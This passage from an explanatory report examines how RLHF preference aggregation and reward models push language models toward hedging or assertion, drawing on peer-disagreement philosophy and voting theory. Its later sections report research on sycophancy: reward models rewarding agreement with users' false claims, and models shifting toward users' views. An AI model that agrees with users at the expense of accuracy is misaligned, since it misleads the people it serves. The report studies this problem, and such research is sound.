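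Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, supports a similar view with the example of two friends splitting a restaurant bill. One calculates that each person owes $43, and the other gets $45. They have been equally accurate in the past, and neither is unusually tired or drunk. Christensen thinks each should become less confident and treat the two figures as about equally likely. On this view, learning that a peer disagrees is useful because it gives people a chance to correct their mistakes.

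The steadfast position is that people can sometimes keep their view, or most of their confidence in it, when a peer disagrees. Kelly defends a moderate version. Suppose two people have the same evidence, which supports 20% confidence in a claim, but one is 80% confident and the other is 20% confident. Giving their opinions equal weight would move both to 50%, as though the evidence no longer mattered once they had formed opinions about it. Kelly also imagines two people who both misread evidence that supports only 30% confidence and end up 70% and 90% confident. Averaging would seem to make 80% reasonable for both, just because they had told each other their opinions.

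Kelly concludes that people should weigh the original evidence together with the opinions of their peers. Even a mathematician who has found a valid proof should lose some confidence if colleagues independently judge it to be flawed. The opinions of enough independent peers can outweigh the original evidence.

The two positions lead to similar conclusions in many cases. Kelly agrees that the judges of the horse race should suspend judgment, because what each saw is new evidence for the other. Both sides also allow a diner to dismiss a friend's figure of $450 per person when the whole bill is less than that. The positions differ most when people can examine the evidence for themselves.

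Kelly accepts that if someone knows only that two equally informed people are 20% and 80% confident in a claim, they can reasonably settle on 50%. A developer who sees only the raters' votes is in a similar position. But if the developer can check the answer against reliable sources, the votes alone should no longer decide the label, and Kelly's argument supports relying mostly on the sources when their evidence is strong.

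Conciliation does not always lead to suspended judgment either. Elga says someone who disagrees with 99 independent peers about an arithmetic problem should become extremely confident in the majority's answer. He also argues that people need not suspend judgment on every political controversy. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and about many related questions, such as whether humans have souls. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these, so she doesn't regard Beth as equally likely to be right about abortion. This reasoning seems to let people discount anyone with a different outlook, although Elga says they should still listen to opposing arguments. The argument is also little help to developers who want to merge labels impartially, because they would first have to decide which raters have better political judgment.

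Neither position supports concluding from disagreement that there is no fact. One horse won the race unless there was a tie, and the bill has a correct total. The judges and diners have reason to doubt themselves because they may have got the answer wrong.

A more tolerant response is that both sides may be reasonable. Christensen tests this view with two doctors who study the same patient and favour different explanations of the symptoms, each with 65% confidence. One gives more weight to simplicity and the other to fit with the data. If the first doctor's explanation is right, the patient needs an excruciating treatment. Christensen argues that this doctor can't comfortably prescribe it while admitting that the evidence supports the colleague's opinion equally well. Even if both opinions are reasonable, at most one explanation is correct.

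In a later article, Christensen sets aside the separate debate over whether lasting moral disagreement shows that there are no objective moral facts. In AI ethics, LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) call values "unambiguously relative" in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*. Someone who accepts this can still hold that the number of jobs lost to a higher minimum wage is a matter of fact, even if whether the loss is worth it depends on a person's values.

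## How averaged comparisons score an assertion against a hedge

In the earlier minimum-wage example, answer A asserts that raising the minimum wage reduces employment, B denies it, and H hedges. When raters' judgments are pooled, either A or H can score highest, depending on what raters think of the hedge, how consistently they choose, and which other answers they see.

### From votes to scores

Suppose answers *a* and *b* have scores *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*). Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a rater prefers *a* is

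P(*a* over *b*) = exp(*r*(*a*)) / [exp(*r*(*a*)) + exp(*r*(*b*))] = σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)),

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%.

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Each comparison adds a loss of

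−log σ(*r*(winner) − *r*(loser)),

which is large when the losing answer has the higher score. If there were only two answers and H won 61% of the comparisons with A, the total loss would be lowest when the formula also gave 61%. This requires a lead for H of log(0.61/0.39), or about 0.45 points.

With three or more answers, one set of scores usually can't reproduce every percentage. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that the average win rate the scores predict for each answer still equals its average win rate in the data, apart from a correction for the small penalty that developers add to stop scores from growing without limit.

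This is why the scores rank answers by Borda count, or average win rate. The proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues assumes unlimited data, raters who compare every pair equally often, and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, find that DPO is equivalent in their idealised setting. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, cite the Borda result as a leading example of a training objective that acts as a voting rule, whether or not its designers intended it to.

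### How the hedge wins or loses

Suppose 60% of raters rank the answers A, H, B from best to worst, the other 40% rank them B, H, A, and everyone votes accordingly. A beats both rivals by 60 to 40, so its average win rate is 60%. H loses to A but beats B by 60 to 40, so it averages 50%, and B averages 40%. A gets the highest score even though no rater puts H last. A model trained on these scores will tend to state the majority's verdict as plain fact, which is consensus deference in the weak sense.

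Suppose that 40% of raters prefer A, 40% prefer B and 20% prefer H, as in the original minimum-wage example. If the supporters of A and B all rank H second, H beats A by 60 to 40 because B's supporters and H's supporters choose it over A. H beats B by the same margin. H gets the highest score although 80% of the raters prefer another answer.

The result reverses if A's and B's supporters find the hedge evasive and rank it last. H then loses to each rival by 20 to 80 and gets the lowest score, although everyone's first choice is the same as before. First choices alone therefore don't determine whether pooling favours a hedge.

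Gârbacea (2026) claims in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that if 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer nuanced caveats, averaging will favour directness. She also claims that aggregation forces models into a middle position that may satisfy neither side. These claims seem to conflict, but both can be right for different groups of raters. The majority prevails when the choice is only between directness and caveats, while a middle answer wins only if enough raters on each side prefer it to the opposite view.

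Real raters are less consistent than these, and their inconsistency carries information. Suppose raters split into two equal camps, and each rater values their own camp's answer at 2, the hedge at 1 and the opposing answer at −2. These values are the rater's utilities. Each rater chooses with logistic noise, which means the Bradley-Terry formula holds for that rater's own utilities.

A's supporters choose H over A with probability σ(1 − 2), or 27%, and B's supporters do so with probability σ(1 + 2), or 95%. The average is about 61%, so H beats A, and by symmetry it beats B by the same margin. If these raters always chose the answer they valued more, the two camps would cancel out and all three answers would tie. Noise breaks the tie because raters choose against their own preference more often when the difference in value is small, as it is for A's supporters comparing A with H.

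The same reasoning gives a general condition for two equal camps. Let *own*, *opp* and *h* be the utilities that raters give to their own answer, the opposing answer and the hedge. H beats A if more than half of all choices go to H:

σ(*h* − *own*) + σ(*h* − *opp*) > 1.

Since 1 − σ(*x*) = σ(−*x*), this is the same as

σ(*h* − *opp*) > σ(*own* − *h*).

The logistic function always rises, so the inequality holds exactly when *h* − *opp* > *own* − *h*, or

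*h* > (*own* + *opp*)/2.

The hedge wins if raters value it above the midpoint between the values they give their own answer and the opposing one. At the midpoint all three answers tie, and below it the hedge loses. In the example, the midpoint is 0 and raters value the hedge at 1. If they thought it was evasive and valued it at −1, it would lose 39 to 61.

The hedge can still win when the camps are unequal. If 60% of these noisy raters support A, H has an average win rate of 61% and A has 53%. A won in the first example with the same split, but here A's supporters sometimes choose the hedge over their own answer, while B's supporters almost never choose A over the hedge. A overtakes H only when about 70% of the raters support A.

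The table gives each answer's average win rate against its two rivals, which ranks the answers in the same order as the Borda count.

| Raters | A | B | H | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% rank A, H, B; 40% rank B, H, A | 60% | 40% | 50% | A |
| 40% A first, 40% B first, 20% H first; others put H second | 45% | 45% | 60% | H |
| 40% A first, 40% B first, 20% H first; others put H last | 65% | 65% | 20% | A and B tie |
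| Two equal camps with noisy choices | 44% | 44% | 61% | H |
| Noisy camps, 60% for A and 40% for B | 53% | 36% | 61% | H |

### What votes reveal about strength of feeling

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that scores learned from comparisons alone are not guaranteed to show which answer raters value most on average, even with unlimited data. Their proof needs only two answers, which could be an assertion and a hedge. Suppose that in one group of raters, half value the hedge 3 points above the assertion and half value it 1 point below, so the hedge is better by 1 point on average. In a second group, half value the hedge 1 point above the assertion and half value it 3 points below, so it is worse by 1 point on average. If raters always vote for the answer they value more, both groups split 50–50, and no method can determine from the votes which group produced them.

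Logistic noise would distinguish these two groups, because the first would choose the hedge 61% of the time and the second 39%. But noise is not always enough. Procaccia and colleagues prove that with just two raters and two answers, no algorithm can always recover the average of the raters' scores, even with unlimited comparisons and both raters following the Bradley-Terry model.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooling does rank answers by average utility if raters' departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, under mild conditions on that distribution. Contested questions are unlikely to meet this requirement, because raters who like A more than average tend to like B less, and raters may differ much less over a hedge than over a flat assertion.

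Gölz and colleagues measure how much this can lower raters' satisfaction, or utility. They define a training method's "distortion" as the worst-case ratio of the best average utility any permitted model could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means raters could end up with half the average utility that was possible.

The distortion depends on how strongly differences in utility affect raters' choices. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, and a rater comparing the best possible answer with the worst picks the worst in 1% of cases. If each rater supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.34.

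Gölz and colleagues prove this with an example in which a small minority has strong preferences. With the same error rate, about 10% of raters value one answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 90% value that answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.05. Every comparison splits about 50–50, because the minority almost always votes for its answer and the majority leans only slightly toward the others. Yet the minority's answer has more than twice the average utility of any other.

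The neglected answer could be a hedge, such as a warning that matters greatly to a few patients and mildly annoys other readers, or a direct answer that a few people urgently need. Distortion therefore doesn't favour either kind of answer, and average utility itself measures satisfaction rather than truth.

An alternative method, Nash learning from human feedback, chooses a mix of answers that no rival mix beats on average in head-to-head comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove that it limits distortion to 2.34 at this error rate, which is the best possible guarantee. Standard reward modelling has a worse guarantee. Its distortion at the same error rate is at most about 5.5 if the model is free to move away from its starting point, but if that movement is limited, the worst case grows exponentially as raters' choices become sharper. These bounds describe worst cases, so they don't measure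 how much satisfaction is lost in ordinary training.

### From scores to answers

A lead in score is not yet a habit of hedging, because the language model still has to learn from the scores. If training fully succeeds, the probability that the model gives answer *y* to prompt *x* is

π(*y*|*x*) = π_ref(*y*|*x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*).

Here π_ref is the reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage, and *Z*(*x*) is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β sets how strongly training penalises the model for moving away from the reference, so when β is small, the scores mostly determine the model's probabilities.

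With the two equal noisy camps, H scores 0.45 points higher than A. If the reference model is equally likely to give any of the three answers, training with β = 1 makes the model about 1.6 times as likely to hedge as to assert, which matches the raters' 61–39 split. At β = 0.1, those odds are raised to the tenth power, or about 90 to 1, so the model hedges about 98% of the time even though the raters preferred the hedge only modestly.

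The same step can produce an assertive model. When 60% of raters rank A, H, B and 40% rank B, H, A, the fitted scores are about 0.27 for A, 0 for H and −0.27 for B. A lower β makes the model favor the highest-scoring response more strongly, so with equal reference probabilities it asserts A about 43% of the time at β = 1 and 93% at β = 0.1.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme form, in which minority preferences virtually disappear from a model's answers. With no penalty, a 51–49 split would lead the model to give only the majority's answer. But with a penalty of β = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, the same split would become only about 60–40.

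The reference model also affects how often the trained model asserts or hedges. Suppose the reference model is ten times as likely to assert A as to hedge. In the example with two noisy camps, the trained model would still assert more often than it hedged at β = 1, by about 6 to 1. At β = 0.1, the reward would outweigh the reference model's preference, and the trained model would hedge more often, by about 9 to 1. If the reference model never gave a particular answer, no reward could make the trained model give it.

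Xiao and colleagues generated two answers to each prompt and compared how likely the reference model was to produce each one. With both Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two fairly small language models, one answer was often vastly more probable than the other, while the reward models' preferences were more even. Length may be part of the reason, since each added word lowers the probability of an exact text. This makes the finding weaker evidence about stances, because a model can word the same hedge in many ways.

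Their remedy replaces the usual penalty with a bonus for varied answers, so that the model's probabilities match the preferences implied by the reward model. A first version produced near-gibberish with OPT-1.3B, so they applied the bonus only to answers that were reasonably likely under the reference model. The revised method cut their measure of mismatch by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B.

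Matching preferences would not by itself make a model better calibrated about facts. In the example with two equal noisy camps, a perfectly matched model would hedge in 44% of conversations, assert A in 28% and deny it in 28%. Each user would see only one of these answers, and more than half would get a confident verdict when another user might get the opposite one.

A majority vote before training exaggerates the lead further. If 101 noisy raters compare H with A and developers keep only the winning label, about 99% of the labels favor H, although only 61% of raters preferred it. With the 60–40 split, the same procedure would make support for A look nearly unanimous. Panels of three or five have a smaller effect on the labels, but a low β magnifies it. The table shows the result for the two equal noisy camps, with equal reference probabilities.

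| Raters behind each label | Labels that favour H over A | Odds of H over A at β = 1 | Odds of H over A at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 1.6 to 1 | 90 to 1 |
| 3 | 66% | 2.0 to 1 | About 900 to 1 |
| 5 | 70% | 2.3 to 1 | About 5,000 to 1 |

### Which answers raters compare

All these results depend on the set of answers, because an answer's Borda count is an average over its rivals. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues demonstrated this in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) with Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They trained it to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 artificial comparisons. In the simulated population, 60% preferred blue to red and the rest preferred red. When these were the only options, the model chose blue almost every time.

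The researchers then added green, which everyone ranked just below red. Nobody changed their mind about red and blue, but the model switched to red almost every time. Red now won every comparison with green, which raised its average win rate to 70%, while blue stayed at 60%. If blue stands for an assertion, red for a hedge and green for a slightly worse hedge, adding the worse hedge makes the model choose the better hedge, even though a 60% majority prefers the assertion.

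Adding an inferior assertion can do the opposite. If the five raters whose second choices made H win also judge a copy of A that they all find slightly worse than A, H still wins 60% of its comparisons. But A wins every comparison with the copy, so its average win rate rises from 45% to 63% and it overtakes H.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues also trained a model with a method from the same family as Nash learning, and it kept choosing blue after green was added. In another test, the population had no overall favourite, because red beat blue, blue beat green and green beat red, each by two votes to one. The model from standard training chose one arbitrary colour almost every time, while the model from the alternative method chose each colour about a third of the time. If the three options were an assertion, a denial and a hedge, standard training could produce a firm habit of hedging or asserting,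 even though no majority preferred that option to both alternatives.

Adding a duplicate answer can change which answer wins, even if raters find the duplicate no better or worse than the original. Suppose 72% of the noisy raters support A. A's average win rate is 62.6% and H's is 61.1%, so A narrowly wins. Adding a copy of B, the denial, raises H to 66.1% and A to 65.5%, so H wins. H gains more because it beats B by a wider margin than A does, and B now counts twice.

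Procaccia and colleagues prove that standard reward modelling is vulnerable to near-duplicates in this way. In their demonstration, the language model GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated raters who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Romance had the highest average reward in the original data, but art came first after they added near-duplicates. Giving less weight to answers that resembled others kept the rewards roughly stable. The researchers designed the data to show the problem and note that it does not establish how often duplicates matter in practice.

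These models also handle near-duplicate answers badly. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) gives the example of "dog", "cat" and "feline". Adding "feline" to a choice between "dog" and "cat" should not make a person less likely to choose "dog", since "feline" is just another word for "cat". But if all three have equal scores, extending the Bradley-Terry formula to three options lowers the chance of "dog" from a half to a third. Hedges are easy to reword, so a dataset could contain several versions of "it depends" that raters would regard as one answer.

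The fitted scores also depend on how often raters compare each pair of answers. In one construction by Gölz and colleagues, raters mostly compare two answers with a popular third and rarely with each other. The resulting scores are accurate for the popular answer but put the other two in the wrong order. This error does little harm if the model can give the popular answer, but it becomes serious if the reference model almost never produces that answer, because the choice is then between the two misordered answers. Developers often generate candidate answers with a language model, so that model's existing habits can affect which stances raters compare.

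Averaging can therefore reward either a hedge that most raters liked second best or a verdict that a bare majority supported. Knowing that raters disagreed is not enough to predict which.

### From contested questions to settled ones

The examples so far treat one question at a time, as an election does. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that preference training is harder. Voters usually consider a fixed list of candidates, while raters see only a small sample of the possible prompts and answers, and each rater sees only part of that sample. The reward model has to extrapolate from that sample.

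This suggests that hedging could spread from contested questions to settled ones. If H often wins on contested questions, a reward model might learn to score caveats higher in general. It could then reward a needless caveat on a settled question, such as whether smoking causes lung cancer, even if every rater would have preferred a plain answer. This is a prediction that the voting theorems don't prove. Gölz and colleagues, for example, analyse a single prompt and leave generalisation across prompts as an open question.

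Confidence could spread in the same way. As an extreme case, suppose a reward model gave hedges the same advantage or disadvantage on every prompt, and raters preferred the hedge to the assertion 61% of the time on contested questions but only 10% of the time on settled ones. If raters judged one pair per prompt, they would prefer the hedge in most comparisons only if more than about 78% of the prompts were contested. Below that share, the reward model would score assertions higher on every prompt, including contested questions where most raters preferred the hedge.

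A real reward model takes the prompt into account, so it can learn to reward caveats on some subjects and plain answers on others. To do this well, it needs enough training data on both kinds of subject. A direct test would be to train one reward model on contested prompts alone and another on both contested and settled ones, then compare the scores they give to needless caveats about settled facts.

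## How trained reward models treat disagreement and expressed uncertainty

In experiments, when raters are split between two answers, trained reward models mostly don't give the answers nearly equal scores, although a model that learned from every rater's vote should. Reward models also tend to give lower scores to answers that express doubt, and often give higher scores to answers that agree with the user. Both tendencies could arise even if raters never disagreed with one another.

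### Score gaps on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained two kinds of reward model on the individual judgments behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. One learned from the majority's verdict on each pair of answers, and the other from every rater's verdict as a separate training example. Both started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. For about 500 unseen pairs from each dataset, the researchers converted the gap between a model's scores for the two answers into the chance that a rater would prefer the higher-scoring one. Equal scores give 50%, the lowest possible value.

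| Type of pair | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rater rejected the majority's choice | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Most raters called it a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Raters diverged | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Raters significantly preferred opposite answers | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

Large gaps on divided pairs are unsurprising with majority labels, because a 3–1 vote and a 4–0 vote produce the same label. Training on all the labels shrank the gaps on agreed and divided pairs alike, so the scores still barely distinguished the two. The gaps were slightly larger again where raters had strong and opposite preferences. A different kind of reward model, which predicts HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 ratings directly, separated agreed from divided pairs a little better. Trained on all the ratings, it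 scored the answers 0.68 points apart on agreed pairs and 0.57 apart on divided ones, but 0.69 apart where raters strongly preferred opposite answers.

The Bradley-Terry formula can reproduce a split vote on a pair that many raters have judged. On a new pair, the reward model has to predict from the text alone whether raters would split, which may be hard when they differ over style. For example, a reward model that has learned that raters prefer detail on average could score a long answer far above a short one because they differ so much in detail, even though raters disagree about whether detail is better.

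Optimisation then magnifies the gap between the two answers. On divided MultiPref pairs, the reward model trained on all labels assigned the favoured answer a 66% chance of being preferred, on average. At that figure, a language model trained with β = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities would give the favoured answer several hundred times as often as the other.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied disagreement with much larger panels. They asked 25 people to rate each of 750 answers to 50 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time, and compared the average ratings with scores from six leading reward models. The correlation dropped substantially for the answers that divided raters most, and also for answers that people rated about equally good. Even a good reward model would show some drop, because small errors can change the order of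 answers with nearly the same average rating, and an average of widely scattered ratings is less precise. The result concerns taste more than truth, since the prompts had no single correct answer and many asked for creative writing.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* hypothesizes that discarding disagreement makes a model overconfident, based on an experiment with HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 online posts. Three crowdworkers had labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The researchers trained three classifiers based on BERT, an older language model. The first learned from the majority label and the second from the share of votes for each label. The third made a separate prediction for each of 106 raters and averaged them. On posts that split raters between "hate speech" and "offensive", the majority-trained classifier was 71% confident on average when it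 was wrong, compared with 65% for the classifier trained on vote shares and 50% for the one that modelled each rater.

"Wrong" here means different from the label that two of the three raters chose, so some of these errors match the third rater's label. The classifiers trained on majority labels and on vote shares were equally accurate on disputed posts, at about 58%, despite their difference in confidence. The classifier that modelled each rater was less confident but also less accurate, at 55%, and it recognised only a quarter of the disputed posts that the majority had called offensive.

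The experiment covered one boundary in one dataset and included no reward models. Zhang and colleagues' score gaps are consistent with the hypothesis but don't settle it. A gap measures how strongly a reward model prefers one answer to another, not how confident the preferred answer sounds, so a reward model could strongly prefer a hedged answer.

### The penalty on "I'm not sure"

A public reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, heavily penalised expressions of doubt. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested it with questions about capital cities and 30 common ways of introducing an answer. Plain answers such as "It's Nouakchott" scored 4.03 on average. Emphatic ones, such as "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott", scored 0.82, and hedged ones, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott", scored −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula,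 the gap between plain and hedged answers implies that raters would choose the plain one more than 99% of the time.

Raters' own preferences were far milder than the reward model's. In the datasets used to train it, expressions of doubt appeared in 4.5% of the chosen texts and 5.0% of the rejected ones. In direct comparisons, raters preferred texts that expressed doubt 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatically certain ones. They didn't favour emphatic certainty either, since it was also slightly more common in rejected texts. These figures don't account for accuracy, so raters may have rejected some of the texts that expressed doubt because the texts were wrong.

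In a trivia game that Zhou and colleagues ran with 25 people, however, participants relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers marked as certain. Rewarding plain statements therefore in effect rewards statements that readers take as certain.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) controlled for accuracy by adding the same hedge to right and wrong answers. They tested the OpenAssistant reward model and four newer ones at or near the state of the art on math, general knowledge and common sense questions. Each answer began with either "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Ideally, a reward model capable of the task would rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer.

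All five reward models instead tended to score a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When the right answer carried the hedge, their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one also fell by 22.6% on average. In the cases that caused this drop, a language model would receive a higher reward for a confident wrong answer than for a hedged right one.

Fein and colleagues then corrected the reward models without retraining them. They averaged each model's internal activations, the numbers from which it computes its score, separately for answers with and without the hedge. They used the difference between the two averages as a direction representing hedging, and removed that component from every answer's activations before computing the score. Afterward, each reward model still scored direct answers higher on questions it had ranked correctly, but scored hedged answers higher on questions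 it had got wrong. Apparently, the reward models already contained some information about their own reliability, which a general penalty on hedged wording had masked.

The correction left average accuracy on a broad test of reward models unchanged at 70.1%. Its effect was less consistent when the researchers labelled answers as low, medium or high confidence. At full strength, it raised the correlation between the confidence label the reward model favoured and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, so developers would have to tune it for each model. Fein and colleagues did not train a language model on the corrected scores, so it is unknown whether such a model would hedge more appropriately.

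### Admitting doubt and reporting several views

Both tests of wording used questions with checkable answers and hedges that express the speaker's own doubt. "There are several views" reports other people's opinions, so raters may treat it differently. Doubt makes an answer less useful to someone who wants the name of Mauritania's capital, but a person who asks whether the death penalty is just may welcome a survey of positions, or at least prefer it to a verdict opposite to their own.

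The penalty on "I'm not sure" therefore doesn't show that raters would rate a balanced answer below the midpoint between the two verdicts. A balanced answer would have to fall below that midpoint to lose when raters form two equal and noisy camps. The little evidence on balanced answers suggests that it wouldn't. In Chua and colleagues' Malaysian study, majorities accepted the answers meant to be balanced nearly as often as the one-sided ones, although some of those answers were not clearly distinct.

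Reward models may also overrate vague answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared four reward models with human judges and found that the models favoured such answers considerably more often than the judges did. "It depends on many factors" is vague but doesn't admit any doubt, so a reward model could penalise an honest "I'm not sure" and still reward an evasion.

None of these studies tests both personal doubt and reports of disagreement on both factual questions and questions of value. If raters punish personal doubt but accept reports of disagreement, preference training would change how a model hedges more than how often. Asked about the minimum wage, the model would be less likely to say "A small rise probably eliminates few jobs, but I'm not sure" and more likely to say "Economists disagree". Readers could mistake the second answer for neutrality or even relativism, when raters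 had only shown that they dislike hearing doubt.

### Agreement with the user

Consensus deference differs from sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. A model that defers to the majority view in a population should give everyone the same answer about the minimum wage, while a sycophantic model should give supporters and opponents different answers.

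Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the source of sycophancy in 15,000 comparisons from a dataset collected by Anthropic. They had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and estimated how each feature affected raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters chose. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%, and raters also rewarded truthfulness. When the researchers optimised answers against the reward model behind Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

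*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how a small bias in the data grows. Suppose a user states a false belief, and some possible answers endorse it while others correct it. Each pairing of an endorsing answer with a correcting one has a log-odds that raters prefer the endorsement, which is zero if they split evenly. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters, endorsing answers earn a higher average reward exactly when the average of these log-odds is positive. When it is, even weak optimisation makes endorsement more common.

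Lopsided votes count for more in this average than narrow ones, so a few errors that raters firmly reject can outweigh a mild general preference for agreement. If endorsement wins 60% of the votes in nine pairings and only 1% in a tenth, its average log-odds are about −0.09, and correction earns slightly more reward even though endorsement won nine of the ten pairings.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreement with the user. They took factual questions and added either a mistaken suggestion from the user or a challenge to a first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on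 the others, as the theory predicts.

Fein and colleagues found the same weakness on questions that their five reward models could answer correctly on their own. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favored it in 24% to 63% of cases. The method that had reduced the penalty on hedging failed here, because it could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other problems.

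Raters themselves seem to favour agreement less consistently. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to judge how far each answer endorsed the user's claim and whether the claim deserved endorsement. They took the share of comparisons in which raters chose the more agreeable answer and subtracted the share in which raters chose the less agreeable one. The table gives the difference in percentage points for all claims and for two kinds of moral or interpersonal claim.

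| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Contested moral claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dataset | Crowdworkers asked to imagine they had written the request | +10.6 | +14.7 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | +8.6 | +19.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Raters in five countries | +1.5 | +3.3 | −2.3 |

The two answers most often agreed with the user to the same degree, and much of the preference for agreement concerned valid claims. That weakens the simple explanation that raters like to see users flattered. But a reward model trained on many valid claims could still learn to reward agreement in general. The differences between datasets also suggest that the pressure toward agreement depends on who the raters are and what developers ask them to do. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt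 also judges the answers, since that person may believe the mistaken claim in the prompt. The three datasets differ in too many other ways to test this.

Merging votes does not remove a bias toward sycophancy if most raters share it, just as it does not remove a shared factual error. Shapira and colleagues point out that raters can reward agreement with users on both sides of the same issue, so a dataset that looks politically balanced can still teach a model to agree with everyone.

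*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) argues that sycophancy can undermine attempts to make models represent many views. Suppose half of a model's users think a higher minimum wage reduces employment and half think it doesn't. If the model agrees with each of them, its answers match the spread of opinion across all conversations, but no user sees the opposing view. The paper supports this argument with a small test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o on contested values. Both models tended to move towards the user's view and scored low on a measure of whether they revised their positions for good reasons.

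Such a model behaves across users as though the truth depended on who is asking, but within each conversation it asserts its answer flatly, without the hedges people associate with relativism. A study that only counts hedges, or only checks whether answers are balanced on average, would miss this pattern. Finding the pattern would not show that averaging disagreement caused it, because it can also arise when all the raters have the same bias towards agreement.

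### Political lean without political votes

For *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements, matched by topic and similar in style and length. Three public reward models trained on human preferences all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. Reward models that had not learned from raters' preferences also showed a political lean, so a model's lean does not necessarily reflect the majority opinion of its raters.

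The researchers then trained new reward models with the sole aim of scoring true statements above false ones. They trained models of three sizes on each of four datasets, which covered scientific facts, claims based on Wikipedia, obvious everyday facts, and questions designed to draw out false answers. Left-leaning statements scored higher on average than right-leaning ones in 11 of the 12 combinations, and the gap was usually wider in larger models.

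The left lean was strong on climate, energy and labour unions, but on taxes, both the reward models trained on human preferences and those trained on truthfulness favoured right-leaning statements. On the minimum wage, the models trained on human preferences favoured the left-leaning side, while those trained on truthfulness scored the two sides almost equally.

Fulay and colleagues tested two explanations for the left lean. The first was political content in the training data. Such content made up about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and the lean appeared even after they removed the political content they found. The second was that true statements and left-leaning ones shared similar phrasing, which they tested by training a simple model that used only sequences of up to three words. Shared phrasing could explain the result for the everyday facts, which AI models had written,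 but not for the other three datasets.

Models may also pick up political associations before any of this training. Fulay and colleagues suggest that this explains the differences between topics, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces reward models' value biases to pretraining. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) cites many studies that found a left lean in released models, and some in which the direction of the lean depended on the topic.

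The experiment shows that a reward model can favour one side of a political question even with no rater votes on political questions to average, so a political lean in a model's answers is weak evidence that the model has learned its raters' majority view. The experiment does not show that left-leaning statements are more often true. Many political statements express values, and the reward models may have learned quirks of the datasets instead of truth.

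## AI judges and written rules in place of human raters

Developers train current models with automatic checks, written principles and the preferences of AI judges, as well as human votes. A model could therefore learn to hedge, or to stop hedging, without anyone averaging the judgments of disagreeing raters.

An automatic check compares a model's final answer to a maths problem with the known result, or runs the model's code on a set of tests, and rewards the model if it passes. A model that answers "It depends" gets no reward when the problem has one right answer. Adding a caveat to the right answer usually doesn't reduce the reward, because the check covers only the result. Contested questions have no answer key, so developers need another way to reward answers to them.

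### From a written principle to a reward

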